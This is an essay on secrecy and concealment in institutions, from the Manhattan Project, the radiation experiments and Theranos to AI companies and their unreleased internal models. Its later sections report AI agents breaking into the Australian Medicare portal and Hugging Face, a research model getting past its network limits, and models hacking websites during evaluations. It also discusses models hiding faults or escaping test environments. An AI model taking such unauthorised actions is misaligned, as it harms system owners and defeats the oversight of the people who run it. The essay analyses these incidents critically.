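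In December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months (Leviero, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*). His "best guess" was that it could otherwise have been ready in about the spring of 1944. The episode at Columbia cannot account for the whole delay, because less than a year passed between the ban on exchange and the British message. In his notes Szilard also blamed poor funding before 1942, poorly divided authority over buying materials, and four months lost on an engineering firm that the scientists considered incapable of the job.

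Szilard was not a neutral witness either. In an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Groves recalled and agreed with a warning from James Conant, Bush's colleague, that Szilard wanted the scientists to run the project and resented those who did. This is a good reason to distrust the eighteen-month figure, but it does not explain away the mistake at Columbia.

Szilard objected to the third premise more generally in his notes. He argued that no one can tell in advance who will invent a better method, so the only safe course is to give the basic facts to a fairly large number of able people. A need-to-know rule requires a manager to judge whose ideas will matter before anyone has had them. A manager may be able to do this for a machine operator, but it is much harder for a researcher or someone looking for faults.

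Szilard also described how the rule weakened oversight. Scientists could not put a collective opinion on record because they could not discuss the question together. He wrote that competent people often recognised a decision as a mistake when officials made it, but the officials did not admit it until four or eight months later. At one meeting the scientists agreed unanimously that the arrangements for buying materials might wreck the Chicago project. Nobody recorded this opinion or sent it to Bush, who learned of the problem only gradually, through private conversations.

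### What happened to 11,000 secret inventions

Wartime patents give a better measure of what is lost through secrecy. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a July 1940 law that let the US Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret. The office then suspended the patent application. The inventor could not appeal, and anyone who disclosed their invention risked losing the patent and, after 1941, up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, covering about one in 25 applications. It cancelled nearly all of those still in force on 30 November 1945.

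Gross first examined firms, calculating the share of each firm's wartime applications that had become secret and comparing its patenting before the war with its patenting up to 1960. Firms with higher shares were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted through 1960. Small firms and firms without a wartime research contract accounted for most of it. Patent records cannot show whether these firms invented less or merely stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation, since large firms would have reacted more strongly if firms had only changed their patent strategy.

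Gross then examined whether others built on the secret inventions. Officials tended to choose important inventions, which later patents cite more often in any case, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would have been misleading. But the orders ended almost all at once, so an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years longer than one from 1945. Gross compared each secret patent with others from the same technical class and year, then checked how the gap in citations changed over the war. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open did not show this pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy itself was the cause.

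Gross found no comparable effect for firms with contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that organised much of the wartime research. Those firms could ask permission to disclose an invention, especially to military suppliers. Controlled sharing may therefore avoid some of the harm from secrecy, but the contractors also had a government customer, which could also explain the difference.

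For the other firms, the damage to later invention seems to have been temporary. The gap was largest for patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded, so Gross speaks of a lost generation of inventions rather than ideas forgotten for good. The product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont show a similar recovery. Almost no new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

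The orders also seem to have worked. Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Stems from secret patents did not become more common than stems from the other patents, either in the text of other patents or in books, until 1945. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, though it cannot show what spies took.

The study covers secrecy imposed on firms from outside, not secrecy between teams in one laboratory, and Gross left out the Manhattan Project's own patents. It still gives a reason to take Szilard's general point seriously, because later inventors lost something when they could not see earlier work, even though no official had listed them as needing it.

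### Leaks against faults: an invented example

A calculation with invented figures illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. Suppose also that the project has a serious fault, which each person has a 5% chance of noticing. If people act independently and each has probability *p* of doing something, the chance that at least one of *n* people does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

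| People who know | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that someone notices the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 64% |
| 30 | 14% | 79% |
| 500 | 92% | over 99.9% |

The first premise holds up well here, since going from 20 people to 500 turns a leak from unlikely into nearly certain. But 20 people miss the fault more than a third of the time. Adding ten reviewers raises the chance of finding it by about 14 percentage points and the chance of a leak by between four and five. Whether the reviewers are worth adding depends on how bad each outcome would be and how often projects have serious faults. If one project in ten has a serious fault, they are worth adding when missing it would do at least about three times as much harm as a leak. Missing a fault in a new chatbot feature might not do that much harm. For a system that could help someone build a weapon, both outcomes could be terrible,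 so the decision is much harder.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, so that one person leaking doesn't change the chance that another will. This is often false. If 20 people keep their notes on one server, a single break-in exposes all their notes, however discreet they are. If management treats a whole team badly, several of its members may start talking in the same month.

Colleagues also tend to miss the same faults, because they often share training, assumptions and a boss. Suppose the team cannot see half of all possible faults, perhaps because everyone trusts the same flawed test, and each member has a 10% chance of noticing any of the others. Each member's average chance of noticing a fault is still 5%, but a team of 20 now finds it only 44% of the time. Adding ten more people like them raises this to 48%, and adding any number could not raise it above 50%. Adding ten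 outsiders instead, who lack the blind spot and each have a 5% chance of noticing any fault, raises it to 66%. The outsiders therefore help far more than extra team members would, for the same increase in the risk of a leak.

Compartmentalisation creates blind spots of this kind. At Columbia, neither Szilard nor Fermi was likely to see what separated uranium made possible, because nobody had told them about the other half of the problem. Hiring more people for either group would have done little to change that.

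### Tents in AI companies

OpenAI's "tent" around Strawberry, which became the o1 model, was a strict version of Groves's rule. McKay reports that some employees found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. OpenAI has also vetted its staff more closely, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Vetting addresses the risk that someone inside the tent is a spy, as Fuchs was.

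A secretive AI company can still work quickly. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* relates an engineer's account of how an OpenAI team launched Codex, a coding product, in seven weeks, even though the company was very secretive. A small team with a clear product may need little from other teams. That is probably less true of a team trying to find out whether a new kind of model is safe.

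Safety staff did gain access to the Strawberry project at some point. OpenAI's published credits for o1 list 17 people under "Preparedness Evaluations", which test for dangerous capabilities, as well as internal and external red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The credits do not include the dates when these people gained access. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds* that OpenAI also showed the model to US government officials before its release. Those officials had therefore seen a model that many OpenAI employees could not discuss in their own office, though seeing a model is very different from examining it.

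The date when a safety group is admitted to a secret project matters a great deal. Suppose a team trains a model with a new method and admits the group two weeks before release. The group can still run its usual tests, but it has little time to design new ones, and by then any serious objection means a delay. An engineer outside the project may also have seen a similar method teach an earlier model to cheat on its tests. She can't warn anyone because she doesn't know the method is back in use, and the people inside can't ask her because they don't know what she saw. The Columbia problem can recur this way even if everyone is honest.

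Security staff who are kept outside the compartment cannot protect a server they don't know about or judge whether the people with access to it should have it. If they detect a huge data transfer at night, they can't tell whether it is a secret training run or a theft. They may raise a false alarm that exposes the project to much of the company, or they may learn to ignore alarms from that part of the network, which would help a thief.

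Oppenheimer's test for documents would handle both cases better than Groves's rule. Under it, people get information if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, as it usually would for a safety or security reviewer. A company could name one reviewer of each kind when it opens a tent and record the date each gets access. Two more people could then leak the secret. The reviewers should report to someone other than the project's manager, or they may soon adopt the team's assumptions.

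AI agents could make the tents smaller. If agents do most of the work, a project that once needed 20 people might need five. On the invented figures above, the yearly chance of a leak falls to about 2.5%, but the chance that one of the five notices a serious fault also falls, to 23%. The agents might find some faults themselves, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same ones, and a warning from an agent helps only if one of the five people reads it and is willing to act.

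## When secrecy becomes concealment

Managers who conceal something usually cite national security, trade secrets or an unfinished product, as do managers who keep secrets for honest reasons. An investigator therefore needs questions she can answer from documents and dates, not only from what managers say about their motives.

### A test with four parts

Four questions do this fairly well:

1. Is an authorised checker excluded?
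2. Is the stated reason the real one?
3. Does a truthful record exist?
4. Is there a date or event at which the secret ends?

A checker is authorised if a law, a contract or the organisation's own rules give her a right or duty to look. In this sense, hospital patients are authorised to learn what doctors did to them.

Motives are harder to establish, but it helps to look at how the organisation treats similar information that wouldn't embarrass it. Suppose a laboratory publishes every safety test its model passes and withholds the ones it fails, citing security. An attacker could learn something from either sort of result, so security can't be the whole reason.

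A truthful record is one made honestly at the time and kept. It lets a later checker find what an earlier one missed. An end date matters because without one, nobody has to decide whether to keep the secret any longer, and it tends to outlast its reason. "When the product launches" is better than no end date, though the people who keep the secret may also control the launch.

An organisation that shuts out an authorised checker and gives a false reason is concealing its work, even if every document survives, so adding up the answers like a score would be a mistake. The record and the end date mostly affect how long the damage lasts. The difficult cases are those where the reason is genuine but the checker has to wait. Keeping an inspector out for an hour while engineers seal a leaking tank is very different from keeping her out for a year.

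### The radiation experiments

In the 1940s, doctors working for the American atomic bomb programme injected eighteen people with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. They did not expect the injections to help the patients. In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate this and other cases. Its *ACHRE Report* of 1995 put the number of government-sponsored human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974 at several thousand.

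Officials left an unusually clear record of why they kept the plutonium injections secret. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been deputy medical director of the wartime project, recommended releasing a report on two of the subjects, arguing that it disclosed only what the rules already allowed. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the programme on 1 January 1947, and its officials overruled him. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that a declassification officer thought the report dangerous because it described experiments on people. He warned that the doctors and the government might face "a devastating lawsuit". He thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but the report contained no statement that the subjects had consented.

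Colonel O. G. Haywood made this a general policy in a memorandum of 17 April 1947, which Valtin (2012) reproduces in *U.S. AEC document*. Haywood wanted no document released that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He told staff to classify such documents as secret and to check whether copies had already reached the Department of Commerce or anyone else outside the project. He exempted documents about clinical treatments that benefited patients.

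The same month, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions for future experiments. There had to be some expectation that the patient would benefit, and two doctors had to certify that the patient understood and was willing. The AEC then used these conditions to decide which old experiments it could declassify. The plutonium injections did not meet them and stayed secret. This is close to the comparison the test requires. The AEC based its decision on how an experiment would look to the public or a court, not on what the Soviet Union could learn from it. In July 1947 the heads of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory advised that release would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused.

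In a note to its chapter on secrecy, the committee allows that some officials may have believed bad publicity was itself a danger to national security, presumably because the weapons programme needed public support. But that reasoning would let an official classify any scandal, so it can't count as a security reason in the ordinary sense. It also fits badly with the AEC's choice of reviewers, which included public relations and insurance staff. They were reading medical research reports before declassification at least as late as April 1949.

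The secrecy extended to the subjects and their families, who had a right to know and might have gone to court. In some cases officials hid a person's participation until as late as 1974. Officials did more than classify information. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments describes denials by the AEC that it experimented on people at all, and a cover story for collecting the bones of stillborn infants. From 1951 a presidential order limited classification to matters of national security, but officials could still ask researchers to keep unclassified information from the press. Such requests are harder to trace than classification markings and have no expiry date.

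Much of the story had come out before 1994. In 1986, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a report by the congressional Energy Conservation and Power Subcommittee, described 31 experiments on about 695 people. In November 1993, the *Albuquerque Tribune* published a series on the plutonium subjects, and in December Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that her department would declassify its records. The documents about lawsuits and embarrassment emerged only when Clinton's committee searched for them. Deseret News (1994) reported that officials had maintained for decades that the secrecy served only national security.

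The experiments fail all four parts of the test. No one had specified an event that would end the secrecy. A 1950 report on the plutonium work, which safety officers widely relied on, was not available to the public until 1971. For most of the roughly 4,000 experiments in the committee's database, only fragmentary records survive. Thousands of people have asked the government whether they were subjects, according to *Openness in Government*, and many will presumably never find out.

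AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the radiation probably did less harm than the secrecy and the later dishonesty. This is plausible because most of the experiments used small doses of radioactive tracers, but missing records limited what the committee could learn about the physical harm.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme. It put much of the work into Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The Irish Times' *Bitter legacy of Soviet Union's germ warfare research* counts 19 research institutes, six production plants and more than 25,000 people preparing materials for germ warfare. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, gives a figure of several thousand scientists and technicians, which perhaps leaves out other workers.

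Biopreparat's cover was good because it was close to the truth. Officially, the institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, developed ways to prevent, diagnose and treat diseases such as anthrax and tularaemia. That work also involves growing dangerous bacteria behind locked doors, so neither the bacteria nor the locks would have revealed the programme.

Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the network, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its purpose. American and British leaders challenged Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 British and American inspectors visited Obolensk. Newsweek reported that they found an aerosol chamber and a reinforced chamber for explosive tests. The aerosol chamber alone might not prove much, since researchers can use one to test a vaccine against an inhaled disease, but it is much harder to think of a medical reason for setting off explosions. The Leningrad institute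 also had an explosive chamber, according to The Spectator (1993). Christopher Davis, a British member of the team, later recalled that the lights in one room at Obolensk did not work, so he had to use a torch.

Before this visit, no one was clearly authorised to check Soviet compliance. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Still, the other parties had a right to an honest answer, because they had given up their own weapons, or promised never to make any, in return for the same promise from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government lied to them, and in 1991 it went further and deceived inspectors it had agreed to admit.

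The Soviet government could not have given the real reason without admitting that it had broken the treaty. But some people inside Biopreparat had a reason they believed. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, who later wrote the memoir *Biohazard*, thought the United States had a secret programme of its own. He changed his mind on a return visit to American sites between December 1991 and January 1992, and The Independent reports that he defected later in 1992. Secrecy had also protected the programme from its own staff, who couldn't check the claim that justified their work.

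Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on a further series of visits. A minister's reply to a member of the British parliament, recorded in Hansard (1999), lists visits to four sites, the last in January 1994. The Soviet documents remain closed, so most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who defected or later wrote about their work. They have revealed a great deal, but they also had reputations to protect or improve. The lack of an open record does lasting damage because nobody can use the institutes' own files to correct a participant's memory.

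### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It kept conventional machines made by other companies in one part of its laboratory and its own device, the Edison, in another part called Normandy. Theranos hid how well the Edison performed, but not that the device existed. It advertised its technology and tested its first customers' blood on the Edison.

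The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal agency, regulates clinical laboratories in the United States. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by The Verge (2015), Theranos told employees in Normandy not to go in or out when the agency's inspectors came. The inspectors toured the conventional section and never saw the Edisons. The Edisons were also absent from the agency's inspection documents, which are better evidence than the accounts of the newspaper's informants because the inspectors wrote them at the time.

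Mountain View Voice, reporting on the trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, describes a December 2013 email in which she discussed the inspectors' "path" through the building and how to avoid areas they could not enter. An employee replied that staff would cover the bulletin boards with paper. Holmes's lawyer suggested the aim was to protect trade secrets. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director who testified for the prosecution, asked who would pin a trade secret to a bulletin board. But he also testified that he had not hidden Normandy and would have shown it to the inspectors if they had asked.

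This last point helps Holmes a little, because an inspector who knows that a company advertises a revolutionary machine could be expected to ask where it is. But nobody had told the inspector there was a second room, and a company that plans a route around the machine is counting on her not to ask. Rosendorff's willingness to answer doesn't change the purpose of Holmes's email.

Theranos had trade secrets, and rivals would have liked to see inside its Edison machine. But a trade-secret claim covers a machine's design, not its failure rate, and an inspector could have checked whether the Edison's results were reliable without learning how it worked. When inspectors finally checked, they found that 29% of the quality-control results from the company's own machines in October 2014 had fallen outside the range that Theranos itself considered acceptable, according to Fortune (2016). Theranos had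 continued to use the machines.

Two employees helped expose this. Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes in 2014 about failed quality checks and quit the next day. Dark Daily reports that he contacted New York regulators under an alias and became a source for the *Wall Street Journal*. Erika Cheung, a laboratory technician, also went to the authorities. She testified, according to Dark Daily, that Theranos had gone to "extreme lengths" to cover up what was happening. In August 2015 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, made a surprise inspection. The Verge's *Government says Theranos lab poses immediate threat to public safety* notes that this was the first time federal officials had examined the company's inventions, almost two years after it began testing paying patients. In January 2016 the laboratory regulator told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy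 to patient safety", Fortune reported.

Theranos fails the tests of who was kept from checking, why the work was secret and when the secrecy would end, but part of the record survived. Regulators and prosecutors used quality-control data, emails and inspection papers to reconstruct what happened, whereas patients of the 1940s radiation doctors could only guess what had been done to them. Separate juries convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud. In *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), an appeals court upheld both convictions and a $452 million restitution order. The convictions are about fraud, so they don't settle whether it was unlawful to steer inspectors away from the Normandy lab.

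### Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept, an American news site, reported that Google had been working since spring 2017 on a censored search app for China, under the codename Dragonfly. The app would have blocked websites and searches on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it.

Companies often hide unfinished products from most of their staff, and most Google employees had no particular right to know about its search app for China. The privacy and security reviewers did have that right, because Google's own rules give them the job of checking products. The app raised an obvious privacy question, since the Chinese authorities might demand to know who had searched for what.

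The Intercept reported on Dragonfly again in November 2018, with an account from Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on the project's privacy review before he left Google. Zunger said that Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, did not think the security, privacy and legal teams should be able to question his product decisions. He also said executives shut his team out of a meeting about the project. Two other sources told The Intercept that senior managers often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took no notes.

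Google replied that Dragonfly was exploratory and that the company had consulted many privacy and security engineers, as it always did. It said a full privacy review had to come before any launch, that the project had never reached that stage, and that Google did not cut such reviews short.

Both accounts could be true, since Google could have consulted many engineers while executives avoided the one most likely to object. Google also assumed in its reply that the reviewers' right begins shortly before launch. Keith Enright, its chief privacy officer, had taken a similar position before a Senate committee in September 2018, more than a year after work on the project began. He said that he was not clear on the project's scope, and that his team would be actively involved if Google decided to launch it.

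In December 2018, The Intercept reported that Google engineers had been studying real searches from 265.com, a Chinese website Google owned, to help decide what a planned search app should block. Privacy staff reportedly learned of this from the news coverage and complained that nobody had consulted them. If so, they had not reviewed a decision about people's data that took effect whether or not Google launched the app, which is a reason to doubt that review could wait until launch.

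Without the review rules and the minutes, an outsider can't settle whether Google excluded an authorised checker. If the rules gave reviewers a say during development, executives seem to have concealed part of the project from them. If the rules provided only for a final check, the executives may have followed them, and the fault lies in rules that let a project run for so long unexamined. If managers did avoid taking notes, they made the question harder to answer. Launching the app would have ended the secrecy, but Google never did, and in July 2019 one of its executives told the Senate that it had terminated the project. By then, nearly everything the public knew had come from leaks.

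### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker took information about model design from OpenAI's internal communications. The public learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

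According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI's executives gave two reasons: the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had criticised the company's security, a spokeswoman said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and shared it with the board before he joined.

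OpenAI did far better here than Theranos. The board has the clearest duty to check the executives, and it knew. The employees also knew, and people who want to hide something don't usually let their employees know about it. Customers whose data was safe had at most a weak claim to be told.

The government's position is much less clear. American laws on reporting data breaches mostly concern personal information, and the hacker had taken technical secrets, so it is doubtful that the FBI counted as an authorised checker in 2023. But the FBI was best placed to test the executives' belief about the hacker, on which they based their decision not to call it. A skilled foreign spy would try to look like a private individual, and a company has no intelligence files to check him against. The executives may nevertheless have been right.

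The stated reasons also don't quite explain the silence. OpenAI might not have had to announce the break-in, because no customer data was lost, but that is not a reason to keep it secret. The company may have feared attracting other hackers, or it may have been embarrassed. The published account supports neither explanation over the other. OpenAI set no public date for disclosure, and the break-in became public only when people told a reporter about it. The secrecy had no good public justification. Whether it was concealment depends on whether the government had a right to know, which American law had not clearly settled.

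### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was trying to answer questions about medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and took both public and non-public files.

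For the next several weeks, nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The letter came 83 days after the break-in, but the first 54 days raise a question about monitoring, since people can't conceal what they don't know. The test applies to the remaining 29 days, or slightly more if the team found the incident before recording it.

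Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and told reporters that he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In a statement quoted in the same article, OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* adds that the company was cooperating with the investigation, but none of these statements explains the 29-day delay.

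Services Australia was entitled to know about a hole in its own server, whatever the law required OpenAI to report. Its systems had not detected the intrusion, so it had no other way to find out. The usual argument for keeping a security flaw quiet also supports telling the owner. Researchers who find a flaw commonly delay telling the public so that the owner has time to repair it, but they tell the owner promptly because the repair can't begin until they do.

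Even if a month was slow, the delay could still have an innocent explanation. The security team had to pick real break-ins out of an enormous number of runs, establish what the agent had done and check that its own account was accurate, all in the weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the team could have sent a short warning at once and the details later.

The notice was fairly candid. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The email listed what the model had done, including reading parts of internal program files and creating a small test file, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an address meant for tips from the public, labelled "security vulnerability", and staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later. If OpenAI had wanted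 the government to know quickly that its agent had broken into a government system, it would presumably have telephoned.

OpenAI evidently had a truthful record, since it could describe the agent's actions almost two months after the event. It also ended the secret itself by writing to the agency, without waiting for a journalist to find out. Both facts make deliberate concealment less likely, but they don't show what people at OpenAI were doing between 12 August and 10 September. Internal messages from that period would support the innocent explanation if they showed engineers checking log files, but would suggest something closer to the AEC in 1947 if they showed managers discussing headlines. Katy Gallagher, the minister who released the correspondence, could table only what the government held, which didn't include the messages that would settle the question.

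The same papers raise a smaller question about the government's own delay. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. The public learned of it on 24 September. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They had a legitimate reason to wait, because their technicians were still securing the server and working out what the agent had taken. Some of them may also have wanted time to prepare for awkward questions about why nobody had noticed the breach for almost three months.

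## Unreleased AI systems used inside the companies that build them

Only OpenAI could run the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so nobody at Services Australia could have learned beforehand what it could do. AI companies use many systems they have not released, including some they never will. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term "internal deployment" for when a company makes an AI system available only to itself. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

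Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the company gives it privileged tasks, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model. This definition is better for assessing the risk of accidents, because a model that can change the training systems is dangerous whether or not the public can chat with it. The narrower definition is more useful for judging how far the companies are ahead of what everyone else can see.

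### What can happen before release

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's tests and known faults. Customers then try the model, and independent researchers look for flaws the company missed. Before the release, outsiders depend on leaks and what the company chooses to announce. Fortune (2026) learned of Anthropic's Mythos in March 2026 from a draft announcement the company had accidentally exposed. Anthropic confirmed only afterward that it was testing the model, which it called "the most capable we've built to date".

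The practice of checking AI models at release comes from ordinary products. METR compares it to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because buyers and their families bear most of the risk. A powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

Companies want to use their best models for AI research as soon as the models work. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, AI was generating over a quarter of Google's new code, and Google's engineers had an internal assistant trained on the company's own data. A year later, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic judged that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice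 as fast. Its staff had reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. If a model that writes training code or produces training data has a hidden fault, it can pass that fault on to its successors.

Thieves can steal a model before its release. METR points out that withdrawing a released model from customers does not prevent theft, because the weights still exist. Access can also leak by accident. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

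Staff and contractors can misuse a model, often with fewer safeguards than customers face. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where hired workers question its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic at the time. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not appear to come from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

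The Next Web describes another case, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. This may be the contractor incident the press reported that month.

An unreleased system can also do harm by itself. Unreleased models carried out both the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare break-in. According to unwire.hk (2026), a Hong Kong technology site, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an internal research model got past the limits on its network access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) criticises Anthropic for a similar failure. By his count, its models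 had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. A test before release would have come too late in all these cases.

### How far ahead the companies are

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the company announces it. He calls this a guess and offers no data, but it is still useful because he has worked in such a company. The estimate covers only the time until an announcement, and outsiders may wait much longer to use the model.

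When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition. AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI would not release the model for months. People knew roughly what it could do, so the gap that Kokotajlo estimates had already closed, but independent researchers could not examine the model for dangers.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Lean proofs are unusually good evidence about a closed system because a mathematician can check them without trusting OpenAI. But a correct proof shows only what the model could do at its best, not how many attempts failed or how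 the model behaves when it has access to a computer network.

The newest evidence is also the vaguest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The number of sources makes the claim of a large gap hard to dismiss, but "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and employees alarmed about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

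Anthropic gave much more detail about a model it calls Model 2 in its Risk Report of August 2026. It described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but a smaller improvement than Mythos Preview was over its predecessor. Mowshowitz compares two of Model 2's results. On Anthropic's general capability index, it led by about 1.5 points, which he equates to only about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but Model 2 beat both by a wide margin. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't bother to give it many general skills.

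Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, although it had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Nobody, including Anthropic, therefore seems to know precisely how far Model 2 is ahead of the company's released models, and the gap has no natural end if Model 2 is never released.

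### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Kokotajlo is mainly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. There is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030.
2. Its leaders will keep the system secret for months while they use it to build more powerful ones.
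3. Only a few dozen people will check whether it is safe, and an equally small group will decide which of their warnings to heed.
4. These people will probably mistake a dangerous system for a safe one.
5. Even if the system is safe, whoever controls it will have unprecedented power over everyone else.
6. Openness would cost less than people think, because rivals are already racing and foreign spies will find out anyway.

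He concludes that it would be both unsafe and unethical to train AGI in secret.

The forecasts of AGI by about 2030 that Stix and colleagues collected are easy to doubt because they came from the heads of AI companies, who benefit when people think their technology will soon transform the world. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the independent scientists Stix and colleagues cite, placed it between 2028 and 2043. A system that could do most AI research and hide its own faults would raise the same problems without being AGI in Kokotajlo's full sense.

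Kokotajlo expects secrecy because company leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing funding. An AGI project would also need fewer people, since the AI would do much of the work. But companies that need investors and recruits have strong reasons to boast. OpenAI publicised its mathematics models, and Anthropic disclosed Model 2 without waiting for a leak. Total secrecy therefore looks less likely than Kokotajlo suggests. Selective secrecy is still quite likely, because a company can announce a proof and say nothing about the model's attempts to escape its test environment.

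Small groups can make good decisions. Kokotajlo mentions the physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, calculated in secret that it was safe, and were right. But they could use known laws of physics, and he points out that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a large AI model will develop in training. When calculation can't settle a question, it helps to have more people with different ideas looking for mistakes.

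One proposal would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to any model that a company still uses internally. One of them could get the model to explain a dangerous method, such as how to make a pathogen, and pass it on. Anthropic's trouble with 50,000 contractors gives some reason to take this risk seriously. Limiting access to a few hundred carefully vetted researchers would be much safer, and they would probably still find most of what the company's own team had missed.

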